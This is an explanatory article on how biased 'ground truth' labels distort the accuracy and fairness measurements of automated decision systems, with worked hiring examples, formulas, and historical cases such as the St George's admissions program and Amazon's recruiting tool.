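# Biased reference labels: when the "correct" answers used to judge an AI system encode human prejudice

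## What is a reference label, and when is it only an earlier judgement?

A reference label is the recorded answer that people treat as correct when they check the output of an automated system. A hospital testing a program that reads chest X-rays compares the program's output with recorded diagnoses. An employer testing a program that sorts job applications compares its picks with past hiring decisions or performance ratings. Practitioners usually call these labels the "ground truth", but someone had to supply them. If that person was prejudiced, or worked in an institution that treated groups differently, the labels can contain the same prejudice. A system that reproduces it then scores higher than one that avoids it.

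The worry predates machine learning. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023) by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, describes an example from the 1960s. The testing researcher T. Anne Cleary asked whether knowing a student's race helped to predict college grades once the student's test score was known. The grades she used as her standard were themselves teachers' judgements.

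### Training on labels, then scoring against them

Most of the systems at issue are built with supervised learning. A developer collects examples, each a pair (x, y), where x holds the known details of a case (such as an applicant's experience and test score) and y is the label, often 1 or 0. An algorithm then searches for a rule f whose predictions, Ŷ = f(X), match the labels Y as often as possible. The developer keeps some of the examples, perhaps a tenth, out of training and then runs the finished rule on this test set to see how often Ŷ matches Y.

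The best possible rule by this standard answers 1 when P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of cases with details x that have a positive label, is above one half. The formula uses only recorded labels, so if managers gave lower ratings to equally good workers from one group, the best rule predicts lower ratings for them too, as long as something in x reveals the group. Deleting the group column rarely prevents this, because many details that each correlate slightly with group membership can together reveal it.

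So a biased list does harm in both training and testing. The test set is normally a random slice of the same list, and *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) points out that it is similarly likely to be biased. Suppose a manager wrongly marked good workers from one group as poor. A rule that has learned to do the same predicts "poor" for a similar worker in the test set. The label there is also "poor", so the evaluator counts the prediction as correct and the test results don't reveal the error.

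Researchers can watch the damage happen when they cause it themselves. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, took existing datasets and flipped a chosen share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. They did this in the training and validation data only and left the test labels alone, so the comparison exposed the error. An employer with twenty years of personnel files has no untouched copy to compare with. (Even in the experiment, "unbiased" test labels are free only of the bias that the researchers added; whatever the original datasets contained is still there.)

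### The label and the thing it stands for

Y is the recorded label, and Y* is the quantity the decision-maker wanted to know. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses this notation for cases such as job performance (Y*) and supervisors' reviews (Y), or creditworthiness (Y*) and loan default (Y). It uses the term "measurement model" for an assumption about how Y relates to Y*. Developers often leave this assumption unstated, but using Y without adjustment amounts to assuming that Y = Y*.

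Held-out data cannot be used to test that assumption because it does not include Y*. A system can therefore predict Y very well and still be a poor guide to Y*. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment from Chouldechova and colleagues in which you imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what would still worry you. If the label is a supervisor's review, you would still worry that the supervisors were biased.

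Labels can differ from Y* in two ways, which *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) illustrates with height. Each reading from a ruler equals the true height plus a small error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings converges on the true height. On dating websites, by contrast, men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Because this error depends on gender, collecting more profiles would make the estimated height difference between men and women more precise but would not remove the error.

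The ruler is an example of random label error, which affects all groups equally. The dating profile is an example of label bias, a gap between Y and Y* that differs systematically between groups. Random error can make a model less accurate even at modest rates. Repeated labelling reduces random error but does not remove label bias. Label bias can also arise without malice. For example, a clinic that is hard to reach by bus will under-record illness among people without cars.

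Writers differ on what "label bias" covers. The Coleridge Initiative's textbook chapter *Bias and Fairness* includes badly chosen outcomes, such as arrests when the real interest is in crimes. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), an account of practice at Facebook, treats the choice of label as a separate matter. The broader meaning is more practical here because a badly chosen outcome and a badly recorded one can both create a gap between Y and Y* that is wider for one group.

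### Where labels come from

Many labels are past human decisions. For example, a bank might grade its new lending software by how often it agrees with decisions the bank's loan officers made over ten years. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* treats software that copies people's informal judgement as a distinct form of automation, and essay-scoring programs that copy human graders are another case of it. In the bank's test, the label Y is the officers' decision, while Y* is whether the applicant would have repaid. Agreement with Y therefore measures how well the software imitates the officers, rather than how well it predicts repayment.

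A proxy record is a variable that somebody already collects and that seems close enough to what a developer wants to predict. For example, a letting agency that wants to predict who will be a bad tenant might use the number of complaints from neighbours. Google's *Datasets*, a guide for developers, contrasts proxy labels with direct labels, which are identical to the thing predicted, and calls proxies "always a compromise". Developers accept this because institutions keep records for their own purposes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that hospitals, for example, collect much of their data to support billing. The cost of care is therefore often used as a proxy for illness.

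A proxy can look impersonal and still contain somebody's judgement. The textbook's *Introduction* gives the example of a bail risk score trained on later arrests instead of judges' bail decisions, which removes the judges' prejudices from the label but adds the effects of discriminatory policing. Similarly, rating sales staff by the number of sales they close, instead of by their managers' reviews, replaces the managers' prejudices with those of customers. Failure to appear in court is different because the court can record it directly.

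Annotators supply labels when no record exists. For example, a newspaper might pay three people to mark each reader comment as hostile or not, and keep the majority verdict. The annotators' instructions, backgrounds and attention on the day all affect the labels.

The remaining source of labels is another model. For example, a photo archive might have a large AI model tag two million portraits by occupation, then grade a smaller model on how well it matches the tags. People in the field call labels "gold" if experts made or checked them, and "silver" if a model generated them without such a check. Language models now also grade the output of other language models, a practice that *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines using measurement theory. Ceccon and colleagues warn that semi-automated labels are especially likely to compound existing biases. One reason is that the model supplying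 the labels was usually trained on annotators' verdicts or old archives, so an earlier judgement can pass through several systems before someone treats it as the correct answer.

### Facts that someone recorded badly, and answers that are judgements

Whether a person had the disease (Y*) is a fact that doesn't depend on what the chart contains. The doctor may have skipped the test or misread the scan, and may have done so more often for some patients than for others. A biopsy or a later follow-up could in principle correct the record.

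Is this comment offensive? No biopsy exists for that. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put the difference into a formula. In the ordinary case, the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t is

Y<sub>ijt</sub> = μ<sub>j</sub> + ε<sub>ijt</sub>,

where μ<sub>j</sub> is the one true answer for the item. The error ε combines the difficulty of the item, the annotator's lasting tendencies and passing lapses such as tiredness. The claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth fits this model, and an annotator who marks it false has made a mistake. For hate speech or sentiment, Chew and colleagues allow the true answer to differ from one annotator to the next. Two people can then disagree without either having slipped.

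Label bias can still apply to judgements, but only once someone has stated what Y* is. Bakalar and colleagues separate whether a content policy is good from whether reviewers apply it correctly. Once a platform has written down its policy, Y* can be the correct application of that policy, and reviewers who apply it more harshly to one group's posts produce label bias in the ordinary sense. More careful labelling will not resolve whether the policy itself is fair, because that is a dispute about values.

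Many of the labels that matter most in people's lives mix fact and judgement. Creditworthiness is one example, which *Introduction* describes as a construct that lending created, not a property that people have or lack. In one dataset from the US Federal Reserve, a borrower counts as a bad performer after a payment 90 days late, a new collection account or an adverse public record. The missed payments are facts, but setting the cutoff at 90 days rather than 60 is a judgement that changes which borrowers count as bad performers.

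Job ratings are harder still, because one group's ratings may be lower on average for several reasons. The managers may be prejudiced, the workplace may be hostile enough to reduce real performance, or the group may have had worse schooling. We can't tell from the ratings alone which of these explanations apply, and it isn't obvious which of them count as label bias. For example, a hostile workplace changes Y* if Y* is how well people did their work, so the rating may be accurate. But the rating is biased if Y* is how well they would do in a decent workplace.

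### The measures, on one invented table

Suppose a firm tests a screening program on 200 past applicants, 100 in group a and 100 in group b. Y = 1 means the firm's files list the applicant as suitable, Ŷ = 1 means the program recommends the applicant, and A is the applicant's group. The four counts below form a confusion matrix for each group.

| | Suitable, recommended (true positive) | Suitable, rejected (false negative) | Unsuitable, recommended (false positive) | Unsuitable, rejected (true negative) |
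|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Group b | 16 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

The words "true" and "false" in these names refer only to agreement with the files. The usual measures are ratios of the counts.

| Measure | Definition | Group a | Group b | Needs Y? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all people for whom Ŷ = Y | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| False positive rate | Share of the unsuitable whom the program recommends | 10/50 = 20% | 16/80 = 20% | Yes |
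| False negative rate | Share of the suitable whom the program rejects | 10/50 = 20% | 4/20 = 20% | Yes |
| Positive predictive value | Share of the recommended who are suitable | 40/50 = 80% | 16/32 = 50% | Yes |
| Selection rate | Share of all people whom the program recommends | 50% | 32% | No |

Fairness tests compare such numbers across groups. Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, and this program passes. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, and the program fails because it recommends 50% of group a and 32% of group b. Calibration across groups applies to scores, and requires that among people with the same score, the same share turn out positive in each group. Many writers also want the score to equal that share, so that 70% of people with a score of 0.7 are positives. If we treat the recommendation as a score with two values,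 the program fails calibration too, because 80% of the people it recommends in group a are suitable, compared with 50% in group b.

Passing one test and failing another is no quirk of these numbers. Write p for the share of a group with Y = 1, TPR for the true positive rate (one minus the false negative rate) and FPR for the false positive rate. Then

positive predictive value = TPR·p / (TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p)).

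Both groups have TPR = 0.8 and FPR = 0.2, so the predictive value is 80% when p = 0.5 and 50% when p = 0.2. When p differs between the groups, a program that finds some of the suitable people and makes some false positives cannot have both equal error rates and equal predictive value across them. But p is the share of people labelled suitable, so if the firm's files understate suitability in group b, part of this conflict comes from the files.

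Demographic parity is the only measure in the table that you can calculate without the firm's files. It needs only the program's recommendations, which went to 50 people from one group and 32 from the other. The notation in Ferrara (2026), *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, shows the same split, with ⊥ meaning "is statistically independent of". Demographic parity is Ŷ ⊥ A, which does not include the label Y. Equalized odds is Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, independence among people with the same label, and calibration is Y ⊥ A | Ŷ, so both include it.

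Any test that uses the reference labels assumes they are correct. Bakalar and colleagues observe that papers on fairness commonly admit that labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) notes that comparing performance across groups does not directly address whether a system predicts what its makers intended, and *Classification* says that satisfying equalized odds against an inadequate target "does no good". Calibration is particularly weak reassurance, because ordinary training often produces it without anyone aiming for it, and only relative to whatever labels the developer supplied. In simulations for *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a predictor stayed calibrated to the biased label for the affected group no matter how large the bias was.

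Demographic parity avoids the labels, but it holds or fails regardless of whether one group is more qualified on average, as Google's glossary for developers explains. A firm could pass by picking carefully from group a and carelessly from group b, as long as it picked from both at the same rate. One compromise is to compare selection rates only among people who are alike in some other respect, such as education. This also needs no labels, but the result depends on which respect is chosen. An employer who excludes a group by demanding degrees that the job does not require would look fair among applicants with equal education.

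## What do biased labels do to measured accuracy and fairness?

In a hypothetical example, a firm has 1,000 job applicants in each of two groups, A and B, and 500 people in each group are suited to the job. The firm's files wrongly list 150 of the suited people in group B (30%) as unsuited. The files contain no other mistakes, so they show 500 suited people in A and only 350 in B.

### A perfect score for a copy of the files

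Suppose a model reproduces the files exactly, selecting 500 people from A and 350 from B. Its accuracy against those files is 100%, and its false positive and false negative rates are zero in both groups, so it passes equalized odds. But it misses 150 of the 500 suited people in B and none in A, and its true accuracy is 92.5%.

A flawless model selects all 1,000 suited people and nobody else, but its measured accuracy is only 92.5%, because 150 of its correct selections in B count as errors. An evaluator choosing between this model and the copy by accuracy would pick the copy.

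A model can copy the files this closely only if the applicants' details indicate which people are mislabeled. If the mistakes fall at random among B's suited people, the model can't predict them individually. Instead, if the details reveal who belongs to B, it learns a chance of suitability for everyone in B that is 0.7 times the true chance. With the usual cutoff of one half, an applicant from A then needs a true chance above 50%, while an applicant from B needs one above 71% (0.5 divided by 0.7).

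When Ceccon and colleagues flipped positive labels in the disadvantaged group, their models consistently found a smaller share of that group's true positives across the datasets. Flipping labels also harmed fairness considerably more than reducing the group's share of the training data did.

### An audit that finds bias in the wrong direction

A second hypothetical model treats the groups equally. It selects 80% of the suited people and 20% of the unsuited people in each group, so it satisfies equalized odds when measured against true suitability. If the mistakes in the files are unrelated to the model's choices, group B divides up as follows.

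| Group B | Selected | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Suited, and recorded as suited | 280 | 70 |
| Suited, but recorded as unsuited | 120 | 30 |
| Unsuited | 100 | 400 |

An auditor who has only the files cannot tell the second row from the third, so the 120 suited people the model correctly selected count as false positives.

| Measure | True value, both groups | Measured, group A | Measured, group B |
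|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 400/500 = 80% | 280/350 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 100/500 = 20% | 220/650 = 34% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 400/500 = 80% | 280/500 = 56% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 71% |

The auditor would conclude that the threshold for group B is too low, since the model seems to select many more unsuited people from B than from A, and the obvious remedy is to raise it. If the scores of suited and unsuited people follow two bell curves of equal width, raising B's threshold until its measured false positive rate is 20% means that the model selects about 60% of B's suited people instead of 80%. The correction creates unfairness instead of removing it, and it harms the group that the files already misdescribe.

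### The general formulas

Let π be the share of a group that is truly positive, and let ρ be the share of those positives that the files record as negative. An asterisk marks a rate measured against Y*, so TPR* is the true positive rate an auditor would find with correct labels. The derivation assumes that, among truly positive people, errors in the files are independent of the model's prediction.

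Start with the people recorded as negative. They consist of the true negatives, a share 1 − π of the group, and the mislabelled positives, a share ρπ. The model selects the first at the rate FPR* and the second at the rate TPR*. Dividing the selected by the total gives

recorded FPR = ((1 − π)·FPR* + ρπ·TPR*) / (1 − π + ρπ).

The people recorded as positive are a share (1 − ρ)π of the group, and the model selects (1 − ρ)π·TPR* of them. The factor (1 − ρ)π cancels, so

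recorded TPR = TPR*.

The number of people selected doesn't depend on the labels, but only a fraction 1 − ρ of the correctly selected people count as correct. So

recorded PPV = (1 − ρ)·PPV*.

The first formula is a weighted average of FPR* and TPR*, with a weight of ρπ/(1 − π + ρπ) on TPR*. In group B that weight is 150/650, or 23%. The distortion grows as the model gets better. A model that selects at random has equal FPR* and TPR*, so its recorded false positive rate is correct. The flawless model has an FPR* of 0 and a TPR* of 1, so its recorded false positive rate in group B is 23%.

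The effect also depends on how common positives are. If only 5% of the group were suited, the same 30% mislabelling would raise the second model's false positive rate from 20% to about 21%, but its positive predictive value would still fall by 30% in relative terms. Two auditors who use different measures can therefore get very different impressions of the same files.

### When the mistakes depend on the person

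The independence assumption often fails. Suppose the managers who filled in the files overlooked good applicants with career breaks. A model trained on those files learns to reject people with career breaks, so it tends to reject the same good applicants the managers overlooked. The recorded true positive rate is then unreliable.

The second model shows how much this can matter. It still selects 400 of B's 500 suited people, and the files still mislabel 150 of those 500. The only change is in how much the model's choices overlap with the files' mistakes.

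| Suited people in B whom the files mislabel | Recorded TPR | Recorded FPR | Recorded PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 selected and 30 rejected (independent) | 80% | 34% | 56% |
| 50 selected and 100 rejected (greatest overlap with the model's rejections) | 100% | 23% | 70% |
| 150 selected and none rejected | 71% | 38% | 50% |

In the middle row, the model seems to find every suited person in B but actually misses a fifth of them. The copying model is a more extreme case, because every suited person it rejects is also mislabeled in the files. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derive bounds on the true rates without assuming which people are mislabeled.

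### Which fairness rules withstand which errors

Developers use labels to build fairness into a model as well as to judge a finished one. They look for the most profitable or accurate rule that meets a fairness condition, such as equal false positive rates across groups. They check that condition against the labels they have. If those labels are biased, the rule may not meet the condition when measured against people's true outcomes.

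Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, analyzed this for a firm that accepts everyone whose score exceeds a threshold, with a separate threshold for each group. They first assumed that the labels understate the share of suited people in the disadvantaged group by the same factor at every score, as in the example here. Thresholds that satisfy demographic parity on the biased data then also satisfy it on the true data, because changing a label doesn't change how many people have each score. Thresholds that equalize true positive rates on the biased data also equalize the real ones, because the errors remove the same fraction of suited people at every score. This doesn't hold for false positive rates, because the mislabelled people tend to have high scores and are recorded as negatives.

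The result changes if the mistakes favour the advantaged group. Suppose the files are correct for B but list 150 of A's 500 unsuited people as suited. If the second model selects 30 of those 150, it selects 430 of the 650 people in A listed as suited. It seems to find 66% of A's suited people, compared with 80% of B's, while the recorded false positive rate stays at 20%. Liao and Naghizadeh prove more generally that with this kind of error, equal false positive rates remain equal but equal true positive rates usually do not.

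| Error in the labels | Demographic parity | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group's positives recorded as negative | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails in general |
| Advantaged group's negatives recorded as positive | Holds | Fails in general | Holds | Fails in general |

Their experiments mostly agree. In the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, they flipped the labels of men below that threshold. As they flipped more labels, the violation of equal true positive rates grew with a fitted slope of 0.544, compared with 0.001 for demographic parity. The exception was the German credit dataset, where equal true positive rates held up. Liao and Naghizadeh attribute this mainly to the small number of unqualified people in the older, advantaged group and to true positive rates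 that were already close to 1.

A fairness rule that survives biased labels only keeps the groups equal to each other. When suited people in the disadvantaged group are mislabelled as unsuited, the thresholds rise for both groups, so the firm turns away suited people from group A as well. This may still be much better than no fairness rule. In an experiment with FICO credit scores, Liao and Naghizadeh treated the recorded repayment rates as true and then lowered those of Black borrowers. They also assumed that a default costs the lender ten times what a repaid loan earns. Without a fairness rule, the lender would have excluded all Black borrowers even at fairly low levels of bias, and every fairness rule they tried prevented that.

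These guarantees require that the label errors be of one kind and in one group. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) allows errors in both groups and in both directions. It gives a small example in which equalizing true positive rates on biased labels harms the group whose labels are correct. Errors in the applicants' scores, rather than their labels, can make all the rules in the table fail.

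Even in the simplest case, a score calibrated to the files understates every true chance in group B by 30%, so a score of 0.56 means a 56% chance for someone in A and an 80% chance for someone in B. In *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025) prove that enforcing equal calibration on biased labels necessarily leaves the groups miscalibrated to the true labels.

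### Counting selections instead

Neither kind of label error affects demographic parity, and the copying model fails this test because it selects 500 people from A and 350 from B.

But suppose another firm has identical files and they are correct, because its group B really does contain only 350 suited people. A model that reproduces these files also selects 500 and 350 people, but it makes no mistakes. Both models violate demographic parity by the same amount. We can't distinguish the two firms from their labels and predictions.

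Other fairness measures have the same problem. In *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, Hinnefeld, Cooman and colleagues (2018) tested six of them on records of about 130,000 Americans, each with a score for how likely the person was to sign up for a state agency's services. They created label bias by counting white people as positive from a score of 0.3 and Black people only from 0.7, instead of using the unbiased cutoff of 0.5 for both. In one experiment, they first made the groups alike by keeping only the white people's records and assigning race at random. All six measures then correctly rated the unbiased data as the least biased.

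In the other experiment, the researchers kept the original groups, in which 54% of white people and 12% of Black people were positive at the unbiased cutoff. All six measures now showed substantial bias even when the researchers had added none, and most barely changed when they added label bias. The difference between groups was extreme, and the score they treated as the truth came from another model. Still, an auditor with a single real dataset is worse off than they were, because there is no unbiased version to compare it with.

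### Two assumptions about an observed difference

Interpreting the gap between 500 and 350 requires an assumption about the people behind the files. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, named the two usual ones. They distinguish the "construct space", which holds the qualities a decision-maker cares about, from the "observed space", which holds what somebody measured. "What you see is what you get" is the assumption that the two spaces are essentially the same. "We're all equal" is the assumption that the groups are essentially alike in the construct space, whatever the measurements show. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives simpler, exact versions. Applied to labels, the first is that Y = Y* and the second is that Y* is independent of A. Group B has 350 suited people under the first assumption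 and 500 under the second.

Friedler and colleagues use college admissions to show why someone might hold either assumption. A college may want students who are already at a high level when they apply. If grades and test scores measure that well, the first assumption is reasonable, and the fair course is to treat applicants with similar records alike. Forcing equal admission rates across groups would then mean treating equally prepared applicants differently.

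There are two arguments for the second assumption. One is that the measurements are wrong. Friedler and colleagues cite research showing that questions on the verbal part of the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently for African-American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability. The other is that the groups do differ when they apply, but because of circumstances beyond the applicants' control, such as the quality of the local school. The college then decides to treat the groups as if they were equal.

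Friedler and colleagues note that the mathematics is the same for both versions. But the first is a factual claim that a better test of ability could refute, while the second is a view about what a college should hold against people, which no test score could settle.

If the data are accurate, treating similar individuals similarly is the only method that is fair in the sense Friedler and colleagues define. If the groups are alike underneath and the data distort them, equalizing outcomes between groups prevents discrimination, while treating people according to their recorded similarity passes the distortion on. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) concludes that the quarrel between individual and group measures is largely misplaced, and that the underlying disagreement is about whether to trust the data. Someone who trusts the data can express that trust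 through an individual measure, such as similarity between people, or a group measure, such as equal calibration across groups.

Both assumptions can also be false at once. Suppose group B really has 420 suited people and the files list 350 of them. The copying model misses 70 suited people, while a rule that takes 500 from each group must accept at least 80 unsuited people from B. Friedler and colleagues allow for such mixtures, but note that people who suspect biased data often assume full equality in practice, because they can't observe the construct space.

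### Is the trade-off between fairness and accuracy real?

Many papers on fair machine learning report that enforcing fairness reduces accuracy. The argument is that a fairness rule excludes some models, and the best model in a smaller set can't be more accurate than the best in the larger one. This is true of accuracy measured on the labels the developer supplies, which may be biased. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026) similarly object that fairness methods usually impose their constraints while still predicting the observed decision, which may itself be unfair.

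In the worked example, the apparent loss of accuracy comes entirely from the biased labels. If the copying model must select 500 people from each group, and the 150 it adds from B are the mislabelled ones, its measured accuracy falls from 100% to 92.5%, while its true accuracy rises from 92.5% to 100%.

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) tested this argument in *Unlocking Fairness*. They needed data with both biased and unbiased labels, so they simulated them, as an earlier paper on fairness had done. In one set of experiments, they took records of defendants in a Florida county, treated recorded reoffending as the truth, and selected cases so that the groups had equal reoffending rates. They then added label bias and trained ordinary and fairness-aware classifiers. The fairness-aware classifiers sometimes did worse than the ordinary one when measured on the biased labels, but they did better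 on the unbiased labels, and their lead grew as the researchers added more bias.

If the groups are equal by construction, a rule that pushes predictions towards equality has an advantage. Wick and colleagues concede that the idea can seem to assume its conclusion, but they reply that a model which selects at random is also fair, so fairness alone doesn't guarantee accuracy.

The worked example supports them. If the copying model chose its 150 extra people at random from B's 650 recorded negatives, only about 35 of them would be suited, and true accuracy would fall from 92.5% to about 88%. Demographic parity determines how many people the model selects from B but not which ones, and in this example it improves accuracy only if more than half of the additional people are suited.

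Reviewers had similar reservations about the execution. They found both the technical contribution and the experiments lacking, but NeurIPS 2019 accepted the paper for its ideas.

There is little evidence from real datasets that have both a biased label and a less biased one for each person. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used a dataset of 856 students that records a person's guess at how each student would do in school and the student's actual result. They trained models on the guesses. Fairer models were less accurate when scored against the guesses, but accuracy and fairness improved together when the models were scored against the actual results. This is better evidence than a simulation because real people supplied the biased labels, but it comes from a single small dataset, and Defrance and colleagues expect that some bias remains in the actual results.

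Liou (2026) gives the current statement of the argument in *Fair Learning with Biased Labels*, a poster at a symposium held during the machine-learning conference ICML. Liou attributes the trade-off partly to the category error of confusing an observation with the construct it stands for. The paper assumes an unbiased distribution whose labels are corrupted at different rates in different groups. Because those rates are unknown, the method is minimax, meaning that it optimizes for the worst of the possible unbiased distributions. The developer minimizes the error on the observed labels minus a correction with an explicit formula, so training needs only the biased data. On partly simulated datasets, this improved both accuracy and fairness on the unbiased distribution compared with ordinary training. The method depends on an explicit assumption about how the labels went wrong, and some of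 the trade-off can remain even when that assumption is right.

The trade-off between accuracy and fairness remains, for example, when the groups really differ and the rule demands equal selection rates. If B has 350 suited people and the files are correct, taking 500 from each group means accepting 150 unsuited people, and true accuracy falls from 100% to 92.5%. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) cites a theorem by Menon and Williamson that maximum accuracy and this kind of fairness are compatible only if the target is independent of group membership. Wick and colleagues saw the effect when they used the Florida records without first equalizing the groups. Fairness initially reduced accuracy even on the unbiased labels, and began to improve it only after they had added enough label bias.

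Equal error rates are a less demanding requirement, since a flawless model meets it even when the groups differ. But real models make mistakes, and may make more for one group because they have less useful information about it. As *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) explains, if nobody can improve the predictions for the worse-served group, the only way to equalize the error rates is to worsen the predictions for the other group. Collecting more data can sometimes improve predictions for both groups.

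The answer also depends on what Y* is. Leininger and colleagues define the target as the outcome people would have had in a world where race or sex had no causal effect on it, directly or indirectly. The groups' positive rates are equal in that world, so demographic parity, equalized odds and equal predictive value can all hold at once, and the trade-off with accuracy disappears. In their running example, a loan applicant may have more debt because of past discrimination. In the imagined world, the applicant would have less debt and be more likely to repay. But the lender depends on repayment in the actual world. If Y* is actual repayment, the records may be accurate, and a lender that approves the groups at equal rates may have more defaults.

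## What happens when a system is graded against past human decisions?

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to choose which applicants to interview, which was part of his own job. He and the other assessors read written applications and rejected about three-quarters of them. About 70% of the people they interviewed got an offer. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen studied how he and his colleagues chose, then wrote a program that mimicked them. He wanted to save time and hoped to remove inconsistencies in how the staff treated applicants.

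Franglen tested his program much as developers now test a trained model. He adjusted it until its scores matched the panel's, and in 1979 the computer and the assessors both graded that year's applicants. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial that the AI Incident Database reproduces, reports a correlation of 90–95% between the two sets of grades. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening. The reference label Y was the panel's grading. The comparison did not measure the intended quantity Y*, which was presumably suitability for medicine.

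### Sixty applicants a year

The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. The Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under the Race Relations Act, later found that a non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score. Being a woman took off three points on average.

In *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020), then a senior lecturer at the school, describes asking an administrator in November 1986 to enter the same candidate twice. Lower scores were better, and the candidate scored 19 as a white man, which meant an interview, but 37 as a non-white woman, which meant rejection. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties.

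Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission, which found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. A minister told the British parliament that the school accepted that the allegations were proven (Hansard, *st georges medical school*, 1988). The school later offered places to three people it had rejected.

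At least two internal reviews had failed to remove the bias. Collier writes that a senior committee examined the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. When staff later questioned the rules about names and birthplaces, Franglen replied that the rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference. If the goal was to match the panel, this was a reasonable defence. Lowry and Macpherson agree that the program only reproduced the panel's existing bias.

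The agreement rate could not have revealed the problem. Suppose the panel itself wrongly refused 60 of 2,000 applicants each year and gave their interviews to 60 others. A program that corrected exactly those decisions and copied all the rest would differ from the panel in 120 cases, so it would agree with the panel 94% of the time. That is within the range Franglen reported for the program that discriminated. (The calculation treats his figure as a share of matching decisions, as IEEE Spectrum does.)

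Collier's test needed no labels, because he changed two fields and compared the scores. Nobody could have done this with the panel, because its members would have noticed a second copy of the same application. IEEE Spectrum argues that discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time, and that the school was caught only because it had put its biases into a program. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. But Lowry and Macpherson point out that these shares are hard to interpret without knowing who applied to each school.

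### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's attempt at automated screening used models that learned their penalties from past résumés, not from handwritten rules. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models gave applicants one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reports that they marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. They also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

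Amazon edited the models to be neutral to the terms it had found, but this didn't guarantee that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The models also often recommended unqualified people, and their results were close to random. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

There is little evidence that this case involved biased labels, though people often cite it as an example. Dastin relied on five anonymous sources and did not report whether the models learned from hiring decisions, later performance or just the text of past applications. A model that rewards similarity to past applicants could penalize women because few of them applied, even if recruiters had judged every applicant fairly. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

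### What agreement with recruiters can show

An employer who wants a language model to screen résumés can score it the way Franglen scored his program, by how often it agrees with recruiters. As with the bank's lending software, a high score means the model imitates the recruiters well enough to replace them without changing many decisions.

Let r be the share of decisions the recruiters got right, measured against Y*, and let a be the share on which the model agrees with them. Then

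a = P(agree, recruiters right) + P(agree, recruiters wrong) ≤ r + P(agree, recruiters wrong).

If recruiters are right in a fraction r of cases and a model agrees with them in a fraction a, the model must repeat their mistakes in at least a − r of all cases. For example, if the recruiters are right in 80% of cases and the model agrees with them in 92%, it repeats their mistakes in at least 12% of cases, which is more than half of all their mistakes. A flawless model would agree with them in only 80% of cases. A poor model could also score 80%, for example by copying the recruiters and then reversing a fifth of the decisions at random.

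The employer doesn't know r, but disagreement between recruiters sets an upper limit on it. If two recruiters read the same applications and disagree on a quarter of them, one is wrong each time, so their average accuracy is at most 87.5%. Agreement doesn't show that recruiters are accurate, because recruiters with the same prejudice will agree with each other.

The employer could learn more by having someone reread the applications on which the model and the recruiters disagree, without knowing which decision was whose. It could also repeat Collier's test by changing an applicant's name or sex and running the model again. This would detect a direct response to the changed detail, but it could miss a penalty attached to something else on the résumé, such as the women's chess club.

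### Résumés that are equal by design

Researchers cannot tell from labels and predictions alone whether a gap between groups comes from biased records or a real difference. To distinguish the two, they can run an audit study, in which they write fictitious résumés, assign characteristics such as age at random, send the résumés to real employers and record who gets a callback. The groups have the same qualifications on average, so a difference in callbacks reflects how employers responded to the characteristic.

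*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when a firm automates biased decisions. It uses data from a 2019 field experiment in which Neumark, Burn and Button sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 openings for jobs in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security in 11 American cities. The fictitious applicants were aged 29–31, 49–51 or 64–66. Callback rates were 18% lower for the middle group and 35% lower for the oldest group than for the youngest.

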